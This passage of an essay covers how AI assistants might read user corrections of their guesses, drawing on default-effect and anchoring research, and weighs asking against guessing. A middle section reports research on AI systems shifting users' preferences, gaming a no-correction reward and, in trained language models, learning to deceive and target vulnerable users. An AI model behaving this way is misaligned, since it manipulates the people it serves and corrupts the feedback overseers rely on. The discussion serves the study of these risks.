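Finally, the method assumes that nobody chooses against the default because it is the default. Suppose some customers distrust the company and refuse whatever it seems to want, so they share only if they have to opt in. They would be among the 40 per cent who share when they have to opt in and the 35 per cent who refuse when they have to opt out, and the method would wrongly count them as consistent in both groups. If they make up 20 per cent of customers, only 20 per cent of customers share under both defaults and 15 per cent refuse under both, so 57 per cent of consistent choosers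 prefer sharing. Without this assumption, 53 per cent is only a minimum for consistent choosers, and the figure for all customers could be anything from 5 to 100 per cent.

### The people who follow the default

Goldin and Reck give two reasons why the other 25 per cent may not want the same things as the consistent choosers. First, the same trait can affect both preferences and attention, as when educated customers care more about privacy and are also more likely to make an active choice. Second, people act against a default when they care enough. If customers who object to sharing feel strongly, while those who favour it have only a mild liking for relevant advertisements, those in favour will more often leave the default alone, so the people who follow the default will be keener on sharing than the consistent choosers.

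A company could learn more by making the default easier to change for some customers. In Goldin and Reck's hypothetical continuation, 45 per cent of these customers share when they have to opt in and 50 per cent when they have to opt out. This raises the proportion of consistent choosers by 20 points, to 95 per cent. The added choosers follow a strong default but not a weak one, and only a quarter of them prefer to share, because consistent sharers have risen by just 5 points. Between 45 and 50 per cent of all customers must prefer to share, so most would rather not, although most of the original consistent choosers preferred to.

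Goldin and Reck applied the method to the company whose pension plan Madrian and Shea had studied. Among 9,887 employees hired around the time of the change, 49.1 per cent enrolled when they had to sign up and 85.9 per cent when enrolment was automatic. This makes 63.2 per cent consistent choosers, of whom 77.7 per cent prefer to enrol. What the remaining employees want depends on what one assumes about them:

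| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They are no keener to enrol than consistent choosers | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| They resemble consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They differ only in how much is at stake for them, given those characteristics | 56.1% | 69.2% |

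The second row has some support in the data, because groups with more consistent choosers also had more people who wanted to enrol. Employees earning over $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The low-paid employees' reluctance may be sensible, because the company's contributions became theirs only after two years and the groups least interested in enrolling were also the most likely to leave before then.

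It is harder to tell whether the default altered preferences. Madrian and Shea thought that employees partly took it as advice. Goldin and Reck reply that if the default contribution rate had looked like a recommendation, employees who had joined earlier would have moved to it once the company introduced it, and they did not. That is reasonable evidence about the earlier employees, but the new ones had less experience to rely on.

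Who follows a default can also depend on what the default is. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (De Bresser and Knoef, 2025) reports a randomized survey experiment in which Dutch respondents could keep their pension contributions unchanged, or suspend or double them for one, three or five years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share of respondents choosing it by 22 percentage points, and a three-year doubling default had a similar effect. But the suspension default most affected people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default most affected patient people, people who don't procrastinate and, especially, impulsive people.

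An earlier version, *Heterogeneous Default Effects on Retirement Saving* (2019), instead emphasizes that the suspension default affected women more and university graduates less. In both versions, different defaults sway different people, but which people is less certain. So if an assistant finds out who goes along with a guess of 23 degrees, that doesn't show who would go along with 13.

Some people follow a default because they don't know about it. *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, a study of low-paid workers in Germany by Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, found that automatic pension enrolment raised participation by 23 points even though most people opted out. The effect was stronger among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled. Their preferences could be quite different from those of people who noticed the default and decided it was good enough.

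### Two guesses for one thermostat

The idea also applies to settings on a scale. In their *Online Appendix* (2018), Goldin and Reck show that if a frame pulls everyone's choice the same way, a person's preferred option lies between their choices under the two frames. For example, if someone turns the heating down from 23 degrees to 20 on one day and up from 13 to 16 on another, they prefer a temperature between 16 and 20.

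We can calculate a single figure for the person's own value if we make a stronger assumption, that their adjustment weight k is the same both times. Their final settings plotted against the guesses then lie on a straight line with a slope of 1 − k, which is the anchoring index. In this hypothetical example the slope is 0.4, so k is 0.6. On the warm day, 20 = 0.4 × 23 + 0.6 × own value, so the person's own value is 18. The cold day gives the same answer: 16 = 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 18.

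The agreement between the two days proves nothing, because a straight line fits any two points. Suppose the person still wants 18 but corrects cold rooms more fully than warm ones, so that k is 0.8 when the guess is too low and 0.6 when it is too high. They would leave the heating at 17 and 20, and the calculation would give a k of 0.7 and a preference of 18.7. It would take a third guess to show that the line doesn't fit.

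If the assistant tries each guess on different people, differences in k distort the estimate of the average preference. Suppose half of all users want 16 degrees and have a k of 0.9, while the other half want 22 and have a k of 0.3. The average settings after guesses of 23 and 13 are 19.7 and 15.7. The slope is again 0.4, but the calculated average preference is 17.5 instead of the true 19. People who correct more fully count for more in the estimate, much as consistent choosers supply all the information in the data-sharing example.

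Thresholds cause a worse error. If the person who wants 18 acts only when the room is more than 2.5 degrees off, they turn 23 down to 20 but leave 19 alone. The line through these two results gives a preferred value of exactly 19. Whenever the person corrects only one of the two guesses, the calculation returns the other guess as their preference, just as the literal reading would. If they leave both guesses alone, k is zero and the calculation gives no preference.

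Wider gaps between guesses avoid this problem but make the person less comfortable. In the example, each guess leaves the room 2 degrees away from the 18 the person wants. If loss grows with the square of that distance, guesses half as far apart, centred on the preferred value, cause a quarter of the loss each day. But random day-to-day variation then matters more, so the assistant needs about four times as many days to measure k equally well. The total loss is therefore about the same, and the person has to make about four times as many corrections.

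A poor guess also mostly harms the people who don't correct it. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023) studied a pension default that was probably not the best rate for employees. Those who stayed at it had incomes about a third lower than predicted, so a poor default can do the most harm to people with less money to spare.

Experimenting can also change k. In *Good nudge lullaby*, De Haan and Linde found that people who had been given good defaults were more likely to follow later defaults than people who had been given random ones, and performed worse later as a result. An assistant that has guessed well for months may therefore get fewer useful corrections when it starts guessing badly. Similarly, a k measured during a period of random guesses may be too high for the period afterwards.

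The assistant can experiment with the least downside when it expects two guesses to suit the person equally well. If those guesses are 19 and 21 degrees, it can pick one at random without making the person worse off on average, and compare the results later. This won't reveal much about someone who ignores small errors, but it avoids making anybody uncomfortable on purpose.

### When the guess changes the preference

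So far the person has wanted 18 degrees all along. But suppose an hour at 23 makes them want 20, and an hour at 13 makes them want 16. They then correct the heating fully on both days, and the assistant sees the same numbers as before. The calculation still gives 18, though the person didn't want 18 on either day when they touched the dial.

There is evidence that defaults can influence people's preferences. *Default pull* describes a 1998 experiment by Korobkin in which law students advised clients in hypothetical contract negotiations. The law's default terms affected which terms the students preferred. Experiments with altered survey answers and opinionated writing assistants have also changed people's stated views.

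One response is to respect the preference the person had before the guess. They formed it without the assistant's influence, so the assistant can't justify its choice by citing an opinion it created. But people also learn from experience. Someone who has never slept in a cool bedroom may try one, sleep better and want to keep the room cool. An assistant that followed the old preference would turn the heating back up.

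Respecting the later preference allows for such learning and serves the person who has to live with the result. But by this standard, a guess can become right just because the assistant acted on it. If the assistant sets 23 for long enough that the person comes to like it, then 23 was right, and so was 13 if they would have come to like that instead.

A more cautious approach is to accept only the comparisons that hold whichever guess came first. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, say that one option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never picks the other when both are available. Suppose guesses from 13 to 23 lead to final settings from 16 to 20. The person never picks 22 when they could have 20, so 20 counts as better than 22. But they pick 17 after some guesses and 19 after others, so neither of those counts as better than the other. Every setting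 from 16 to 20 remains acceptable.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this standard never overrules a choice the person made under conditions that count, and that it draws more distinctions than any other standard with that property. The acceptable range shrinks to a single setting as the guess loses its influence, but it is widest when the guess has the most influence, which is when the assistant most needs guidance. Goldin and Reck object that the approach also reveals nothing about the people whose choices depend on the frame. It can't determine whether sharing is better or worse for the 25 per cent who follow the data-sharing default.

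The standard also requires someone to decide which conditions are features of the choice and which are part of the person's situation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would still matter if someone else made the decision. Seeing the number 23 affects only the person choosing, so it counts as a feature of the choice. Being used to a warm room is more like being hungry, which they treat as part of the person's situation. If someone wants 20 because they have got used to the warmth, setting the temperature to 20 tonight is reasonable, but that doesn't mean the assistant should have got them used to it in the first place.

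### An incentive to change what people want

In the assistance game, the AI cannot gain by changing the person's reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that restriction in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the person's reward can change at each step, and the AI's actions affect how it changes.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories produces a positive total from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the AI can get a higher long-run average reward after the change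 than before it, changing the person becomes optimal once the AI plans far enough ahead.

An assistant rewarded for going uncorrected could face the same incentive. Suppose it earns a point for each day without a correction, and someone's preferred temperature varies from day to day, so that even a well-informed assistant gets corrected every other day. Suppose also that if the assistant kept the temperature at 21 degrees, the person would correct it daily for two weeks, then get used to it and stop. Trying to match their preference earns an average of half a point a day. Keeping to 21 earns nothing for 14 days and a point a day after that, so it earns more in total after 28 days. The assistant gets the same reward whether the person has come to like 21 or has given up.

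A shorter planning period would remove this incentive but could create others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait that a system planning further ahead might avoid.

Changing whose judgement counts doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including these:

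| Whose judgement the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | The AI holds them to preferences they have outgrown |
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
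| Every version of the person, each at least as well off as if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Serving a person's original preferences can change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and continues after he has come to hate it.

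The last standard in the table is the closest to Bernheim and Rangel's. Suppose one version of the person wants 16 degrees, the other wants 20, and the room would be at 15 without the assistant. Any setting from 15 to 17 leaves both versions at least as well off, and the sensible choices are from 16 to 17. If the room would be at 18 without the assistant, any change makes one version worse off, so the assistant can't change it. The standard protects people from harmful influence, but it would also rule out much teaching and therapy.

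Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that most people would welcome. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with something Bob would be glad to have learned, turning him into someone who values it would look like help. No formula based only on the rewards can distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. The examples are deliberately simple and show only that each standard can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled which kinds are legitimate.

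The incentive has since appeared in experiments with language models. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest. An average over all users could easily miss this. The users were simulated and the reward was explicit approval, so the experiment doesn't show that a system rewarded for silence would do the same. But silence is easier to get than approval, since people also stay silent when they don't notice an error.

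Companies may have reasons to shape users' preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards what suits its owner and then appears to serve those preferences. An energy supplier's heating assistant could do this by guessing a slightly too warm temperature every winter.

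Preferences can also drift when nobody gains from it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that repeated choices may reflect earlier exposure as well as existing tastes, and that a harmful pattern can develop while the user and the system both pursue reasonable goals. An assistant that can't plan ahead could still set the thermostat to 23, see the person lower it to 20, and set it to 20 the next day, leaving them used to a warmer house than they would have chosen.

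Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose regulating the influence itself, by limiting how far and how fast a system may shift what people want and checking that people endorse the changes on reflection. In *Constructive Alignment*, they argue that people largely form their preferences through interaction, so there is often no finished preference for a system to discover. Research they cite suggests that choosing changes preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain. In such cases the assistant can most easily decide the outcome, though it is hard to say that its guess overrode anything.

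Limiting an assistant's influence would still require deciding how much is too much and finding a way to measure it. An assistant could partly measure its influence by varying its guesses at random, then letting people choose without a guess some weeks later. If people who started at 23 degrees still choose warmer rooms than those who started at 13, the guesses affected more than the corrections people made at the time.

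## Choosing between asking first and guessing first

An assistant can avoid much of the influence of its guess by asking people what they want before it acts. Whether asking is worth the trouble depends partly on how fully people would have corrected the guess.

In a hypothetical example, people's preferred temperatures average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 3. The assistant sets 20 for everyone, and each person corrects it once with an adjustment weight (k) of 0.6. The mean squared error is 9 before the correction. Afterwards 40 per cent of each person's distance remains, so the error is 0.4² × 9 = 1.44 a day. If asking first leaves an error of 0.5, because people describe their preferences imperfectly, it lowers the error by 0.94 a day. Asking is then worthwhile when the one-off annoyance of the question is less than 0.94 times the number of days the setting lasts. If the question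 is as unwelcome as one day in a room 2 degrees off (a squared error of 4), asking is worthwhile for a setting that lasts at least five days.

| Adjustment weight (k) | Daily error left by guessing | Daily saving from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 8.50 |
| 0.3 | 4.41 | 3.91 |
| 0.6 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 |

When k is 1, guessing leaves no error, so asking is never better by this measure. The two strategies do equally well when k is about 0.76. The comparison also depends on how much preferences vary. If their standard deviation were 1 instead of 3, guessing would leave an error of only 0.16, and asking would do worse. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a similar rule for choices between two options. Always asking beats guessing when the penalty for asking plus the chance of a misleading answer is less than the chance that the best guess is wrong.

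The illustration assumes that people correct the dial once and then leave it alone. If they corrected it again every day with the same k, whether the assistant had asked or guessed first, asking first would save only about 1.1 in total, however long the setting lasted.

An assistant needs an estimate of k to use this rule. The literal reading amounts to assuming k is 1, which makes every question look like a waste of time.

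Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that compares asking with guessing before each reply. It lists possible meanings of a request, simulates how the user would respond to a question or an attempted answer, and asks only if asking has the higher net expected value. They tested it on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. When the user could correct a wrong answer, the assistant asked about half as many questions (1.00 on average instead of 1.94, under the tightest limits on message length), and its final answers were slightly better.

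That is sensible if users correct wrong answers. To check the simulated user, the researchers showed people some of the conversations along with the intended meaning of each question. People would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, including six that conflicted with the intended meaning. The sample is small, but it suggests that real users would let some wrong answers stand, in which case the assistant asks too rarely. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a robot that chooses between approvals, corrections and other kinds of feedback by weighing how much it would learn from each against the effort for the person. The paper also assumes that any feedback the robot gets is accurate, so the robot will choose corrections too often if people under-correct.

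### What a question costs

*Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an assistant weigh the burden of interrupting the user with a question against how ambiguous the request is and how much harm a wrong action would do. OpenAI's rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) quotes, favour attempting the task in most cases. They suggest replacing a trivial question with a stated assumption that the user can correct, and asking when a mistake would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse. The method for asking selectively in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) raised agents' average success rate by 3.7 per cent and added only 0.3 steps per task.

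A question can also influence its own answer. An assistant that asks "Would you like it warmer or cooler than 20?" repeats the first step of the standard anchoring experiment. "What temperature would you like?" supplies no number, but people who can't name the temperature they like may give an answer that is further off than if they had partly corrected a guess. In the illustration, asking first no longer reduces the error once people's answers miss by more than about 1.2 degrees, because a miss of that size gives the same squared error as guessing first, 1.44.

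A draft can help people who don't yet know what they want to say, if it is close enough. In *PeerPen* (2026), users of a tool for writing supportive messages to people in distress found that a draft saved effort when it was near what they meant but added effort when they had to rework it.

Guessing first can also hide the fact that someone has no preference yet. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer about 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. Putting money at stake raised the rate with advice to only 7 per cent. These questions had right answers, but if people react the same way to questions of taste, an assistant that guesses first will rarely hear "I don't know yet", the reply that should stop it from settling on an estimate.

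### How people check the work after a question

Even a good question has a side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision came with three firm requirements, such as installation within a week, and left three preferences open. For half the participants, the assistant asked about two of the preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, before recommending a plan. For the rest, it recommended a plan straight away. Each participant worked through three decisions, and in two of them the plan broke one requirement.

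| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Plans where people asked for a change to suit their taste | 19% | 11% |

The last row suggests that the questions worked. Plans in the second group followed people's answers, while plans in the first group followed options the software had picked at random, so some of the extra acceptance was deserved.

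The faulty plans are more worrying, because people accepted 60 per cent of them when the fault lay in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent when it lay elsewhere. For example, an assistant might ask about installation, hear that the person wants to do it themselves, and recommend a lock that suits this preference but arrives after the deadline. People may treat a topic they have discussed as settled, or they may look less closely at a paragraph that matches their taste. The experiment can't separate these explanations. People also left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24 per cent of the cases where they later said they had spotted the problem.

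Asking therefore reduces the error in whatever the question was about, but it may also lower k for the remaining errors. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run their own extra checks on the parts they have asked about.

The result also makes a low number of edits harder to interpret. *StepWrite* (2025) describes a tool that asks a series of questions, then drafts a message from the user's spoken answers. Users made about 1.5 word-level edits per new message with it, the fewest of the three tools compared, though not significantly fewer than with ChatGPT. The questions may have improved the drafts or led people to read them less carefully.

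### Doing the shared parts first

An assistant can start with the parts of a task that don't depend on the answer to its question, as a cook can make a pie crust before asking which filling the person wants. This postpones the guess and gives the person some finished work to look at when the assistant asks.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tasks with one piece of information missing and supplied it at different points during the task. Sometimes the agent lacked the goal, meaning what it was supposed to produce, and sometimes an input, such as which data to use. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on a test of using software tools.

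| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the expected steps | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal helped a great deal early on but not at all by 70 per cent of the way through the task. Learning about an input still helped a little until halfway, and near the end it did more harm than good. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to how much of the work already depends on the missing information. If 60 per cent of the steps so far depend on it, at most 40 per cent of its original value is left. Their example is an agent that takes 30 steps to build a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Laying out the tables may have looked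 like an uncontroversial first step.

These agents were revising their own work. A person has more reason to leave finished work alone, because it has become a default. Someone who finds the foundation already dug for a square house may settle for one, and the assistant will record that they wanted it. It is safer to ask about the overall goal before starting and leave the details for later.

Models don't yet time their questions well. Gulati and colleagues also ran 100 sessions with each of three models from late 2025. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models don't necessarily ask more. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models had to work out which piece an instruction referred to. With text descriptions, GPT-5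 asked for clarification on 24 per cent of turns and GPT-5.5 on 9 per cent. GPT-5 tended to ask in the right places. With images, it asked on 22 per cent of the turns where a human worker had placed the wrong piece and on 11 per cent of the others.

### Answering before seeing the guess

If the assistant guesses, it can try to reduce the guess's influence on the user. General warnings about AI drafts have had little effect, so researchers have tried changing when and how people see a suggestion.

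In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the right ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or press a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, people in the three slower designs 27 per cent, and people with no AI 49 per cent. The slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the improvement can't be credited to answering first in particular.

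Across all the meals, people did about equally well whether they saw the AI's suggestion immediately or not (56 and 57 per cent). Since the slower designs helped when the AI was wrong, they probably also led people to reject some good suggestions. Participants found these designs more complex, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) found the same drawback among experts. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their first answer. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its diagnosis first did slightly better. Answering first took no extra time, but it made the AI seem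 less useful. Sticking to a first answer can mean ignoring a better adviser on questions of fact, but it does less harm on questions of taste, where the person is usually the better judge.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. A wrong AI assessment reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement.

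People who answer first may change their answer after seeing an AI's guess. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already given their own estimate still moved about halfway to the AI's, and time pressure increased the AI's influence. But an assistant can use the first answer to learn the person's preference, and how far the person then moves shows how much the guess influenced them. The drawback is that the person has to answer a question first.

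An easier alternative to asking first may be to show people the relevant information before the guess. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), estimates covered 68 per cent of the distance from an anchor to the true value when the anchor came after the background information, and 51 per cent when it came before. A heating app, for example, could show last week's temperatures before its suggestion.

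### More time, more options, smaller suggestions

Giving people more time has had mixed results. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) showed 47 people an AI's predictions and asked them to predict whether students would pass a course. When the researchers had reversed a sound prediction, people disagreed with the reversed prediction 48 per cent of the time if they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent if they had 25.

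In a second experiment with 479 people, some had 25 seconds for predictions the AI was unsure of and 10 seconds for the rest. When an uncertain prediction was wrong, these people were right 37.5 per cent of the time, barely more than the 36 per cent or so for people whose time didn't depend on the AI's confidence. The figure rose to 43.8 per cent when the screen also showed whether the AI's confidence was low or high. People working alone were right about 62 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group. People who got the varied times without an explanation also agreed less with the AI's confident predictions, perhaps because the longer times made it seem worse than it was. Extra time seems to help most when people know why they should use it, so an assistant that is only 40 per cent sure of a guess should say so.

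Offering several options with none selected removes the default, but there is little evidence that it reduces under-correction. In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026), ten people wrote replies to hateful posts with a tool that offered several suggestions. They valued the choice, but nine of the ten took longer with the tool than without it. The options also have to differ on the point the AI may have guessed wrong. The AI in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment always proposed four replacements, and when it misread the meal, all four replaced the wrong ingredient.

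An assistant can sometimes list the possible answers instead of asking a question. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite named the actors in several versions of the film. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, direct answers like this scored higher than those of the assistants that could ask questions, although the scoring didn't penalise length. A list works when people can find the right item at a glance, so it would be less useful for four drafts of a long letter.

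An assistant can comment on particular passages of a text and leave the writing to the person. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) had 22 people revise four student essays, two with an ordinary chat assistant and two with AI comments attached to the relevant words. When fixing grammar and style, people using chat pasted an average of 199 words at a time and changed 22.5 per cent of the essay. With comments, they pasted 35 words at a time and changed 6.8 per cent. When improving the argument and structure, they still pasted less with comments, but the share of the essay they changed did not differ significantly.

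People felt more in control with the comments (4.1 against 3.5 out of 5) and much more like the main contributor (4.0 against 2.3). They also found the work more mentally demanding (81 against 52 out of 100). The essays were not their own, and Lou and colleagues did not plant any bad advice, so we can't tell from the study whether comments help people preserve their own views or catch errors. Comments reverse the default, because the writer's words stand unless the writer changes them. An ignored comment is therefore weak evidence that the writer disagreed with it.

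### Which design suits which situation

Asking is worth more trouble when the stakes are high, and a mistake lasts longer when it is hard to reverse. People with firm preferences can answer a question well. Those whose preferences are still forming need something to react to, but the first thing they see will influence them most. The matches below between situations and approaches are judgements based on this evidence, most of which comes from tasks with right answers.

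| Situation | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Low stakes, easy to reverse, firm preference (the volume of music) | Guess, and treat silence as weak evidence |
| A small error that could last for months, firm preference (a thermostat) | Ask one open question at the start |
| High stakes or hard to reverse, firm preference (a payment) | Ask before acting, then check the plan against every stated requirement |
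| Easy to reverse, preference still forming (a wall colour on a screen) | Show several quite different options with none selected |
| Hard to reverse, preference still forming (a new kitchen) | Ask about the purpose, offer samples, and do only work that suits every likely choice |
| A text that must express the person's own view | Let the person write first, then comment on passages |

An assistant often won't know whether a user's preference is firm. It can ask "Do you have a temperature in mind?", which suggests no number and makes "no" an easy answer. A user who says no could try 19 degrees one night and 21 another, and the assistant should wait until they have tried both before drawing a conclusion.
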